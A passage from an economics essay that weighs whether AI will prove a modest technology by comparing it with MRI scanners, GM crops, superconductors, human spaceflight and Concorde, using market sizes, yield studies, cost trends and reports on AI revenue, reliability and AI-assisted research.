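Surgery is the clearest counterexample. The Los Angeles Times printed a scan of a patient's neck in which a ruptured disc was pressing on the spinal cord. Surgeons operated to prevent further nerve damage, without needing a myelogram or CT scan first. The scan showed them where to operate and that the operation was worth the risk. A scan can be just as useful when it shows that surgery would be pointless. And because MRI uses no X-rays, doctors can repeat it during chemotherapy to see whether a tumour is shrinking, and change the drugs if it isn't.

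The early evidence from multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages the nervous system, gives the respondent more support. By 1985 MRI had already simplified diagnosis, which had usually required a hospital stay and an injection of dye. But doctors then could do little beyond treating symptoms and shortening attacks, so a clearer diagnosis spared patients further tests and uncertainty but did not slow the disease. The diagnosis was also less certain than the pictures suggested, since one kind of stroke in elderly patients looked exactly the same on a scan. In 1993 American regulators approved the first drug to reduce the number of attacks. This made the same scan much more valuable, because an early diagnosis could now lead to treatment and doctors could use repeated scans to check whether a drug was working.

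The reply is therefore wrong about MRI as doctors use it, but it is right that MRI's value depends on treatments that other people have to develop, however good the scanner is. The magnet also gets in the way of some treatments. Steinberg and Cohen expected doctors to keep using CT to guide biopsies and operations that involve metal instruments, because those instruments are dangerous near a strong magnet.

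MRI's effect was limited mainly because only doctors, vets and some scientists need pictures of the inside of the body, and because CT and ultrasound already supplied much of what they needed. MRI's dependence on other inventions doesn't explain its modest effect. Electric motors are also useless without machines to drive, but electricity changed society because people found thousands of machines worth driving.

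### Cheaper scanners

Price still limits the use of MRI scanners, and engineers are trying to lower it. One approach is to use weaker magnets. In the first half of 1992, Toshiba sold seven scanners with a field of just 0.064 tesla, less than a twentieth of the strength of a 1.5-tesla machine. Weak-magnet scanners need less shielding and cost less to run, but their signal is faint. Newer software, some of which uses the same machine-learning methods as other modern AI, can recover a usable picture from a fainter signal or a shorter scan. *Five steps to make MRI scanners more affordable to the world*, published in Nature in 2023, suggests that much work remains to be done.

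If such scanners work well enough, they could bring MRI to clinics and countries that can't afford it now. The social saving per scan might be much higher there than in an American hospital, because the alternative would often be no scan. Those patients would benefit greatly, and MRI could become more important in 2053 than it was in 2023. But the gain would come from more people having the same kind of examination, not from new industries using MRI.

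## Genetically modified crops: what was expected and what happened

GM crops fit the analogy with AI better than MRI scanners do. In the 1990s, the head of a leading genetic engineering company and one of the field's best-known critics both predicted that the technology would remake society, though they disagreed about whether that would be good.

### Two traits

Plant breeders have long improved crops by crossing plants and keeping the best offspring, but they can only cross close relatives. Genetic engineering lets scientists give a plant a gene from any organism, including bacteria, which in principle makes a huge range of new traits possible. But almost all the GM crops that farmers grow have one or both of the same two traits, according to *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*, by the economists Hansen and Wingender (2022).

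One of the two traits is tolerance of glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup. Glyphosate kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need to grow. Tolerant crops have a bacterial version of the enzyme that glyphosate doesn't block, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. The other trait is insect resistance. Resistant crops have a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), so they produce a toxin that kills the larvae of certain insects but is harmless to other organisms.

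These traits were comparatively easy to engineer because a single gene can supply either one, whereas growth and drought tolerance usually depend on many genes. They also suited the seed business, because weeds and caterpillars attack crops on tens of millions of hectares and a farmer can see within a season or two whether the seed was worth its higher price.

Neither trait makes a healthy plant grow faster. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee review, distinguishes a crop's potential yield, which it would reach with ample water and nutrients and no losses to pests or disease, from its actual yield on a farm. Killing weeds and insects brings the actual yield closer to the potential but doesn't raise the potential itself. The committee found only one case in which genetic engineering had raised potential yield, a eucalyptus tree that reportedly produced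 20 percent more biomass.

### What people expected

Robert Shapiro became chief executive of Monsanto, then a chemical company, in 1995. According to a business case study from WDI Publishing, he described biotechnology as a way to feed people and help them escape poverty, possibly "leapfrogging the industrial revolution". In a press profile on the website of IATP, an agricultural policy institute, he warned that without "radical change" the doubling of the world's population would lead to an "unthinkable" world of mass migrations.

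Shapiro had a commercial interest in promoting GM crops, but his staff seem to have believed the message. The environmental writer Meadows, who knew several Monsanto scientists, thought they sincerely believed they were helping to feed the world. Investors believed in the business too. Monsanto spent about $8 billion expanding into GM crops, its share price doubled, and most Wall Street analysts expected the growth to continue, according to an article on the International Information Programs website. In October 1996, the Los Angeles Times' *Monsanto’s Faith in Biotech Begins to Pay Off* predicted that agricultural biotechnology would raise world output and ease Africa's food problems.

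Opponents expected changes just as large. The activist Rifkin (1998) predicted in his speech *The BioTech Century* a revolution that would "remake our entire civilization" and called the computer merely a prelude to it. In a passage on crops in E Magazine's *The Biotech Century*, he compared each release of an engineered organism to "ecological roulette", with a small chance of serious and irreversible damage. *Think Twice Before Trying to Outwit Nature* (Rifkin, 1999) cited a Cornell experiment in which pollen from Bt maize killed 44 percent of the monarch butterfly caterpillars that ate leaves dusted with it. Field studies published in 2001 found little danger to monarchs, mainly because caterpillars seldom encounter that much toxic pollen outdoors.

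These predictions meet the analogy's first condition, which MRI did not meet, although Shapiro and Rifkin were often talking about biotechnology as a whole. *All aboard the biotech express* (Krimsky, 1998), a review of Rifkin's book in Nature, listed engineered crops alongside designer drugs and genetic screening tests as products on their way to market. The narrower promise that crops would greatly increase harvests and reduce hunger is still a large one, and it is easier to check.

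### How far GM crops spread

American farmers adopted GM crops quickly. They planted herbicide-tolerant seed on 17 percent of the country's soybean acres in 1997, 68 percent in 2001 and 96 percent in 2025, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Recent Trends in GE Adoption*.

AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026) reports that farmers worldwide planted a record 216.0 million hectares of GM crops in 2025. That is about 14 percent of the world's arable land. *Global GMO acreage remains stagnant*, from Inf'OGM, a French outlet that opposes GM crops, gives a lower share of 4.2 percent for 2024, mainly because it also counts permanent pasture, which isn't used to grow maize or soybeans.

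The outlet's point about concentration is stronger. In 2024, Brazil, the United States, Argentina and Canada had 85.2 percent of the world's GM crop area, and soybeans, maize, cotton and rapeseed made up 99.2 percent of it. Soybeans alone covered about half, according to Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*. Africa, which the Los Angeles Times expected to benefit, had 3.7 million hectares, less than 2 percent of the total, and 94 percent of those hectares were in South Africa.

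GM seed is expensive, so its share of seed sales is much larger than its share of land. IHS Markit estimated GM seed sales at $21.8 billion in 2021, out of $47.2 billion for all commercial seed. In *Trends in the Global Seed Market*, the industry analyst Malhotra put the whole market at $55.7 billion in 2024 and the GM share at nearly half. GM seed sales were therefore less than 0.03 percent of world GDP. As with the Model T, though, sales may be a poor measure of what buyers gained.

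### What farmers gained

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies that compared GM soybeans, maize or cotton with conventional varieties on farms or in field trials. On average, GM crops had 22 percent higher yields, needed 37 percent less pesticide and earned farmers 68 percent more profit. The effects differed considerably between the two traits studied, herbicide tolerance and insect resistance.

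| Average change with GM crops | Insect resistance | Herbicide tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −42% | +2% (could be chance) |
| Cost of pesticide | −43% | −25% |
| Farmer's profit | +69% | +64% (could be chance) |

The overall averages probably overstate the gain on an average hectare. Of the 451 yield comparisons, 353 were for insect-resistant crops, but half of all GM land is planted with soybeans, which were all herbicide-tolerant in the analysis. "Profit" here means revenue minus variable costs such as seed and spray, so a 68 percent rise may be a small sum for a farmer with thin margins.

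Klümper and Qaim checked for the biases that critics suspected. Studies with industry funding did not report significantly larger yield gains, and field trials showed gains about 7 percentage points smaller than surveys of working farms, probably because researchers control pests better on their plots. Yield gains were 12 points higher in journal articles than in other reports. This could mean that journals favoured impressive results, although Klümper and Qaim thought some of the unpublished reports fell short of scientific standards. They couldn't give more precise studies greater weight, because many of the studies omitted sample sizes or the spread of their results.

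### Why national yields showed no break

If GM crops raise yields by a fifth, national harvests should have grown faster after 1996, when the main GM varieties went on sale. The National Academies committee looked for such a change in American maize, cotton and soybean yields between 1980 and 2011. All three rose a great deal, but no faster after 1996 than before. Other researchers had used the same maize data to argue that annual growth had risen from 0.10 to 0.13 tonnes per hectare, but they did not report whether the difference was statistically significant. The committee also considered whether yield growth would have slowed without GM crops, an argument similar to the one defenders of the internet make about productivity, but found no evidence that it would have.

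A real gain could easily be too small to see in national yields. The committee cited an estimate that Bt maize had brought American maize 3 to 4 percent closer to its potential yield. American farmers harvested about 8 tonnes of maize per hectare in the mid-1990s, so the gain would be roughly 0.3 tonnes per hectare. Spread over 15 years of gradual adoption, that adds 0.02 tonnes a year to a trend of 0.10 tonnes a year. A drought can cut the national average by more than a tonne in one season.

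Comparisons between farms can also overstate the gene's effect, because skilled farmers tend to adopt new seed first and companies may put a GM trait into their best conventional varieties. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting nearly identical varieties side by side, with and without the gene. In trials of this kind in Alabama, Bt maize yielded more than its conventional counterparts in two years out of three. Similar trials in North and South Carolina found no difference.

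The largest gains were in other countries. Hansen and Wingender estimated them by simultaneously comparing GM crops with other crops, countries that allowed GM crops with countries that banned them, and the years before approval with the years after. For cotton in India, this means measuring how much more its yields rose after approval than those of other Indian crops, then comparing that difference with the same difference in countries without GM cotton. Their data covered 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019.

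Ten years after a country approved a GM crop, its yield was about 40 percent higher than it would have been without approval. This average obscures large differences because it gives each crop in each country equal weight, regardless of harvest size. In countries with an income and climate like India's, GM maize would raise yields by an estimated 64 percent. In countries like the United States, where frost kills many pests and farmers can afford to control the rest, only cotton showed a clear yield gain. American farmers still buy other GM seeds because the seeds make pest control cheaper. The farm studies are therefore compatible with the flat American trend.

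The 40 percent estimate may be too high. The method controls for anything that affects all of a country's crops, such as weather or economic growth. But if cotton growers got better irrigation at about the same time as GM seed, the extra cotton would count as an effect of the gene. Yields of the GM crops followed the same trend as elsewhere until approval, which is some reason to trust the estimate.

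Hansen and Wingender added up the gains by crop and country and estimated that GM varieties increased the value of the world's harvest by $39 billion in 2019. Without them, farmers would have needed 3.4 percent more cropland, an area about the size of Spain, to grow as much. That benefit is substantial, but it was less than 0.05 percent of world GDP. The estimate leaves out savings on pest control, but those savings would have to be more than ten times the value of the extra harvest for the total to reach the 0.6 percent of national income that Fogel found for carrying farm goods by rail.

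### Bans, missing traits and good alternatives

Most countries ban farmers from growing GM crops. Hansen and Wingender counted only 29 that allowed it and another 42 that allowed only imports. They estimated that if every ban had ended ten years earlier, the 2019 harvest would have been worth $69 billion more, so the world had achieved only about a third of the possible gains from existing varieties.

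| Crop | Loss of 2019 output without GM varieties | Extra 2019 output without bans |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 33% | 13% |
| Maize | 7% | 28% |
| Rapeseed | 2% | 26% |
| Soybeans | 5% | 4% |

The contrast between cotton and maize is good evidence that opposition to GM food limited the gains from GM crops. Both crops have the same engineered traits, but people don't eat cotton fibre, and growers can export it without special permission. Farmers have achieved most of the possible gain from GM cotton but only a fraction of it from GM maize.

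Timing partly explains where GM crops are banned today. They reached Europe during the mad cow disease scandal, when many people distrusted food regulators, and slow approvals gave campaigners time to organise. In South America, Bolivia and Colombia ran risk assessments and field trials at the same time and approved GM crops before the opposition arrived. Peru required one after the other, and its attempt to approve GM crops failed. Bans then spread further because of trade. In 2012, Mexico allowed GM soybeans but immediately withdrew permission because honey producers feared losing sales to Europe.

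Bans can't fully explain the modest impact, however, because the $69 billion and the $39 billion add up to only $108 billion, or about 0.12 percent of world GDP. That amount would have mattered much more to poor African countries with large farm sectors, but for the world as a whole it is far smaller than the impact of electricity or cars.

The calculation covers only varieties that already exist, and companies had little reason to develop GM wheat or rice for countries likely to reject them. This probably explains part of GM crops' modest impact. But useful traits were hard to find even where the rules were favourable. Seed companies have had huge, open markets for maize and soybeans in the Americas since the 1990s, and after thirty years they still rely mainly on the original two traits. Drought tolerance was an obvious next step, but when researchers tested eight engineered drought-tolerant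 maize hybrids in dry parts of South Dakota in 2009 and 2010, the trait made no significant difference to the harvest.

GM crops also had a strong competitor in conventional breeding. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two blades of grass*, estimated that the conventionally bred, high-yielding varieties of the Green Revolution increased yields in developing countries by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. Short-stemmed wheat and rice from that period raised potential yield, which GM crops have barely done. Breeders have even produced maize, wheat and rice that tolerate another family of weedkillers without genetic engineering. As with MRI and CT, a good alternative reduces the social saving from the new technology.

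### The limit on photosynthesis

The respondent in the 2023 discussion blamed physics instead, guessing that thermodynamics would let the best conceivable crop grow about twice as fast. In 2008, the plant scientists Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort had worked out the limit more carefully by following the sun's energy through each step of photosynthesis and subtracting the losses a plant can't avoid. They concluded that wheat, rice and soybeans could turn at most 4.6 percent of the energy in sunlight into biomass, and that maize, which uses a different chemistry, could reach 6 percent. The best crops on record had reached about 2.4 percent and 3.7 percent, respectively, over a full season.

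Dividing the limits by the records gives

4.6 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 1.9 for wheat, rice and soybeans

6 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 1.6 for maize

So the guess of a doubling was close for the best fields of wheat or rice and somewhat too high for maize. Ordinary fields have more room to improve. The limit also assumes that each plant keeps its present chemistry, but some scientists are trying to give rice the chemistry of maize, which would raise its ceiling from 4.6 to 6 percent.

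This ceiling can't explain the record so far. Herbicide tolerance and insect resistance don't affect photosynthesis, so GM crops have never come near the ceiling. In most of the world, the first obstacle was bans. Nearly all US farmers of the main crops adopted GM varieties, so the benefits there were limited first by a shortage of useful traits.

GM crops could have had more than a modest effect despite the ceiling set by agriculture's share of the economy. Farming, forestry and fishing together produce about 4 percent of world GDP, so doubling every harvest might add a few percent at today's prices, though less once food became cheaper. That would be similar to the 4.7 percent that Leunig reported as a ceiling for American railroads, and GM crops would not be cited as a disappointment if they had achieved it.

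### Is the outcome final?

GM crops are still spreading, and fastest in China. Chinese farmers began growing GM maize and soybeans commercially in 2023 and planted about 0.7 million hectares of them in 2024, according to Inf'OGM. AgriBusiness Global reported that China's total GM area then grew by 79 percent in 2025. If the area of GM cotton stayed the same, GM maize and soybeans reached about 3.5 million hectares, five times as much as a year earlier. China grows roughly 45 million hectares of maize, so its GM area could keep growing for years. In Africa, Ghana began growing GM cowpeas in 2025, and several countries have introduced GM maize.

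Europe is loosening its rules on GM crops more selectively. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a provisional deal on new genomic techniques, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from unrelated species. The deal would free plants from most GM rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. It keeps the stricter rules for plants that tolerate herbicides or make known insecticides, so it would do little for the GM crops that now dominate. It might encourage new traits, but Inf'OGM reports that the first two crops made with these techniques to reach the market, a rapeseed and a soybean, have since been withdrawn.

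Golden Rice shows that a promising crop trait can take decades to reach farmers. Scientists engineered the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill children. In 2000, a Time magazine cover suggested that it could save a million children a year. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, but a court there suspended the approval in April 2024 and required new risk assessments. Its value comes from better nutrition, so the limit on photosynthesis is irrelevant to it, and GDP would not capture most of that value.

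Whether GM crops should be called modest therefore depends on which traits and crops are included. "Modest" is fairly safe for herbicide tolerance and insect resistance in today's four main crops, because even without bans the world would have gained only about 0.12 percent of GDP from them in 2019. For genetic engineering of crops in general, the judgment is provisional, because a new trait that greatly raised the yield of wheat or rice, or made them much more nutritious, could change it. No such trait has yet reached farmers on a large scale. Lalartu avoided part of this problem by comparing AI in 2053 with GM crops as they were in 2023. Anyone who instead treats GM crops as a finished case should give the date of the assessment and the traits it includes.

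## Limits in the technology itself, and whether AI shares them

GM crops ran short of useful traits even in countries that welcomed them, and MRI scanners sold only to buyers who needed images of the inside of the body. Changes in the law or public opinion would not have removed either limit. Superconductors, human spaceflight and the supersonic airliner Concorde also ran into limits that came mostly from the technology and its costs. If AI shares any of these limits, that would be a much better reason to expect a modest outcome than the fact that other inventions have disappointed.

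### A narrow range of uses

Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911, but for decades it required cooling the material to about 4 degrees above absolute zero with liquid helium, which is expensive and awkward to handle. In 1986 and 1987, researchers discovered ceramics that superconduct at higher temperatures, the best of which needed only liquid nitrogen, a far cheaper coolant. According to the American Physical Society (APS), two thousand physicists attended a session on the discovery in New York in March 1987, which ended after three in the morning. *A Race Worth Running* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) described a possible revolution in electric power, with levitating trains and faster computers among the forecast benefits. Georg Bednorz, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery, was warier, and his advice in 1988 was to "keep the optimism on a low level" (quoted in Cartwright, *Temperatures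 rising*, 2018).

Superconductors therefore meet the analogy's first condition, as GM crops did, and some of the forecasts included numbers and dates. Conectus, a group of European companies, thought the world market might grow from $2.0 billion in 1997 to $45 billion in 2020, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Conectus releases recent market survey*. NS Energy reported on a study for Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, which forecast that superconductors would win half the market for underground cables by 2013 and half the market for generators by 2021. *Analysis of Future Prices and Markets for High Temperature Superconductors* (Mulholland, Sheahen and McConnell, 2003), a draft for the US Department of Energy, projected American sales of $1.8 billion in 2025 for superconducting motors, transformers, generators and cables.

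The power industry still has few uses for superconductors. Molodyk and Larbalestier (2023), in *The prospects of high-temperature superconductors*, wrote that widespread commercial use of superconductors had not gone beyond MRI magnets, which still rely on the older kind that must be kept colder. *Business models to assure availability of advanced superconductors for the accelerator sector* (2023) puts the whole MRI market at about $4.8 billion in 2021. The second-largest market, magnets for analysing materials, is worth a little over €500 million a year by Conectus's own count.

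Superconductors waste almost no energy, unlike copper, and can carry enough current to produce very strong magnetic fields. An MRI scanner needs the strong field, so hospitals pay for it. A power company mostly wants to move electricity, which copper already does well enough, so it will switch only if the new wire is cheap. Engineers price such wire by the cost of one metre that can carry 1,000 amperes. *Cost Projections for High Temperature Superconductors* (Grant and Sheahen, 1998) cited a general view that the wire would have to cost about $10 on this measure to compete in power equipment. Molodyk and Larbalestier put the threshold at $50, but the actual price was between $150 and $200. Much of the expense comes from manufacturing. Current passes badly between misaligned crystals, so the maker has to align them almost perfectly while growing a ceramic film, a few thousandths of a millimetre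 thick, on metal tape in a series of vacuum chambers.

Better superconducting wire would not have been enough for some expected uses. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1990 that even a room-temperature superconductor would do little for maglev trains in the United States, because most of the cost is land and track. Japan began developing maglev trains in 1962. Its line from Tokyo to Nagoya will open in 2036 at the earliest, according to Nippon.com's *Can Japan’s Maglev Line Project Stay on Track for 2036?*.

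This outcome isn't final either. Nuclear fusion companies want the new wire for their magnets, and one prototype coil used 270 kilometres of it. Molodyk and Larbalestier expected this demand to increase production and soon lower the price to about $100, still twice their threshold. Molodyk is a director and shareholder of a company that makes the wire.

AI has a much wider range of uses. By early 2025 the leading models could handle text, code, images, audio and video, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, and ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users. People in many lines of work already use AI and often pay for it, which is stronger evidence of breadth than the long list of uses that enthusiasts proposed for superconductors.

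AI's largest gap is in physical work. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, points out that robots' fine motor control had fallen far behind language models, and that housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all depend heavily on physical tasks. Even so, an AI that could only do desk work would affect far more of the economy than strong magnets do.

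### Costs that do not fall

When President Nixon approved the space shuttle in 1972, he promised that it would "take the astronomical costs out of astronautics". NASA planned dozens of flights a year, which would have spread the fixed costs of launch pads, workshops and staff over many missions. The shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, and engineers needed months to prepare it for each flight. Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated in Nature in 2011 that the programme had cost about $1.5 billion per flight. The high cost limited the number of flights, so the fixed costs were spread over fewer missions.

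The NASA engineer Harry Jones compared the cost of launching cargo to orbit in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018). The table shows his figures next to what NASA has paid to send astronauts to the space station.

| | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One kilogram, average launch from 1970 to 2000 | $18,500 |
| One kilogram, space shuttle | $54,500 |
| One kilogram, SpaceX's Falcon 9 | $2,700 |
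| One seat, Russia's Soyuz, late 2000s | $21 million |
| One seat, Soyuz, 2020 | $90 million |
| One seat, SpaceX's Crew Dragon (2019 estimate by NASA's inspector general) | $55 million |

Seat prices did not fall even though launching cargo became much cheaper. Russia could raise its price per seat because NASA had no other way to send people to space after the shuttle retired in 2011. Passengers also need air, an escape system and a safe return, so cheaper rockets reduce only part of the cost of carrying them.

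By contrast, the price of AI at any fixed level of ability has fallen. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Dane Vahey of OpenAI claimed that AI models had fallen in price by 99 percent in 18 months, a drop that took solar energy about 40 years. Vahey's company sells AI models, but Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found a similar decline. The price of using a model that could match GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024.

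The cost of training the most capable models, however, cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long unless AI greatly enlarges the economy. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues estimated that this cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, range from $41 million to over $100 million. If the cost grew at the same rate from $100 million in 2023, a training run would cost about $8 billion in 2028 and $630 billion in 2033.

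So the version of AI-Fizzle in which costs rise steeply with each improvement remains possible. It would still differ from human spaceflight, where NASA ended up paying more for the same ride. If progress at the frontier of AI slowed, people would probably still have today's abilities at falling prices.

### A good existing substitute

Concorde flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours, roughly half the usual time. Airlines took options on more than 70 of the aircraft, but only British Airways and Air France bought any, and they flew seven each. Boeing's 747, the first wide-body jet, entered service in 1970, six years before Concorde, and Boeing went on to build more than 1,500 of them. The 747 carried more than three times as many passengers as Concorde and burned about a third as much fuel per seat. Boeing had designed it to be useful for freight because the company expected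 supersonic airliners to take over passenger travel.

In 1997 a return ticket on Concorde between New York and London cost $7,995, over 30 times the cheapest fare on the route. Concorde saved about eight hours over the two flights, so passengers paid nearly $1,000 extra for each hour saved. The difference from a first-class fare was much smaller, which is why Concorde still had passengers. Restrictions on sonic booms over land also limited its routes, but the fares would have kept most travellers away even without them.

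AI's usual competitor is a person, who is slower and more expensive but more dependable. Suppose a firm tries AI first, asks an employee to check the result, and has the employee do the whole job if the AI got it wrong. Assuming that the employee catches every mistake,

expected cost = price of the AI + cost of checking + chance of failure × cost of the employee doing the job

Suppose a job costs $200 in wages, an AI attempt costs $2, checking the result costs $50, and a worker redoes the job whenever the AI fails. If the AI succeeds half the time, the expected cost is 2 + 50 + 100 = $152, a saving of 24 percent. If it succeeds 80 percent of the time, the expected cost is $92, a saving of 54 percent. But if checking costs $150, the firm loses money in the first case and saves only 4 percent in the second. Making the AI free would cut the cost by only $2 in each case, so at this price the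 saving depends mainly on how often the AI fails and how hard its failures are to spot.

Some of the sceptics' best evidence concerns reliability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80 percent chance, the figure was only 27 minutes.

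Some gap between the two figures is unavoidable, but this one is unusually wide. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a model might have the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. The 80 percent figure would then be about a third of the 50 percent figure, because log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 ≈ 0.32. For Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. This suggests that the model failed some fairly short tasks because of what they involved, not just how long they took. An employer would find such failures harder to predict. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with clear answers, and many jobs require a success rate far above 80 percent.

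The gap has not stopped progress. By May 2026 METR put the 50 percent figure for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and it considers its tests unreliable beyond 16 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found that the 80 percent figure was doubling about every 4.2 months. If that trend continued, a gap like the one for Opus 4.5, which is about 3.4 doublings, would mean that employers got the dependable version about 14 months after the undependable one.

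Human workers are also weaker competition for AI than the 747 was for Concorde. Aircraft makers kept making wide-body jets cheaper to run, while wages tend to rise. Workers become more productive when they use AI, but then the firm is paying for AI anyway.

### A ceiling on the gains

Some technologies can't bring large gains however well they work. Mulholland and colleagues noted that very large electric motors usually run at 97 percent efficiency, so a perfect superconducting motor would save at most 3 percent of the electricity, before accounting for refrigeration. They projected that superconducting motors, transformers, generators and cables would together save 10,774 gigawatt-hours in 2025. Americans use about 4 million gigawatt-hours a year, so even if the forecast had come true, the saving would have been about a quarter of one percent. Photosynthesis also limits GM crops, although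 they have not come near that limit.

Nobody has found a comparable ceiling for AI. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thinking on very little power, and there is no known reason why machines could not exceed the human level. Some problems, such as forecasting the weather on a particular day next year, may be unsolvable with any amount of intelligence, but they are a small part of people's work.

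A more plausible ceiling comes from the work that AI doesn't speed up. The Gradient illustrates this with an economy that only writes articles and constructs buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but leaves construction alone, the economy may only double, because people can't live in articles. In general, if customers want the two in fixed proportions,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

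where s is the share of the work that AI affects and k is how many times faster it makes that share. With s = 0.5 and k = 100, the result is 1 ÷ 0.505, or about 1.98. Even an infinitely fast writer would only bring it to 2.

In software, for example, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A 180 percent rise corresponds to k = 2.8 in the formula, and releases would then rise by 30 percent if writing code made up about 36 percent of the work behind a release and AI sped up nothing else. Alternatively, some of the extra code may be trivial, or developers may be putting more into each release. The lack of a matching rise in downloads is more worrying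 for optimists, since it suggests that users had little need for the additional software.

The limit on the speed-up rises as AI takes on more kinds of work. If s reached 0.9, the limit would be tenfold, and if s reached 1, there would be no limit from this source. Most of the disagreement between Lalartu and the respondent is about how far and how soon s will grow. Past forecasts about hard tasks have been poor. The Gradient cites a review of 31 industry predictions about self-driving cars since 1960, in which all 27 that had come due were wrong. But driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so driving has been slow to automate but not impossible.

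### Whether AI pays for its own expansion

The respondent's main argument in 2023 was that AI earns enough to fund more AI. The sums are larger than for the scanner or the seed. OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's was running at over $65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), which relies on one unnamed source. Capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon was expected to reach $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Most of that spending goes on data centres and the chips inside them.

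| | Amount per year | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| MRI market, 2021 | $4.8 billion | 0.005% |
| GM seed sales, 2021 | $21.8 billion | 0.02% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, at the rate of mid-2026 | About $105 billion | 0.09% |
| Capital spending that the four companies planned for 2026 | About $725 billion | 0.6% |

The revenue figure is already out of date, and it leaves out what other companies earn from AI. In late September Axios reported, again from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue alone was close to $70 billion a year. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their spending plans.

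Revenue from AI does not yet cover the cost of expanding it. The two developers' revenue was about a seventh of the four companies' planned capital spending. The comparison is rough, because data centres last for years and some serve other businesses. But much of the money for expansion comes from advertising, older cloud services and investors who expect profits later. According to the Centre for Future Generations, some estimates in early 2025 were that OpenAI would spend more cash than it took in until 2029.

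This kind of loop is not unusual, since any profitable product can fund its own growth until the next unit no longer pays. Mulholland and colleagues built one into their forecast for superconductors, in which more sales would make the wire cheaper and cheaper wire would bring more sales. In the power industry the loop never started, because the wire remained too expensive to attract the first large wave of buyers. AI is well past that stage, but its loop could still stall at a higher level of sales if customers ran out of tasks worth paying for.

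Spending also measures scale rather than benefit. The 0.6 percent in the table is a cost, whereas Fogel's 0.6 percent for the railroads was a net gain. The gain from AI could be much larger or smaller.

Heavy spending can come before a disappointment, as it did with human spaceflight. NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at about 0.7 percent of American GDP, most of it for the moon landings, yet spaceflight headed Lalartu's list. The four companies' plans for 2026 come to more than 2 percent of American GDP. Taxpayers funded the moon landings for national prestige, whereas AI companies have customers whose payments have at least doubled within a year. That growth is good evidence that buyers find AI useful now, but not that they will find it ten times as useful later, which is roughly what investors assume.

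### AI that improves AI

AI can help with the research that produces the next AI, which is a less common kind of feedback loop. Scanners and seeds don't do the research that improves them. If AI's help were large enough, each improvement would speed up the next, an advantage that none of the disappointing technologies had.

The laboratories report fast growth in this kind of work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In September it added that Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February, with people still supervising. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled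 researcher a few days.

These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to make the 26 percent rating. More than half of the OpenAI system's successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). People can also misjudge how much AI is helping them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed in 2026, but the error in self-assessment is still a good reason to want outside checks.

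In one such check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both sets of findings. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they fit the bottleneck argument, in which faster coding leaves researchers waiting for whatever AI still does badly, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in The Gradient, compares invention to a class project where nobody can leave until every student has finished.

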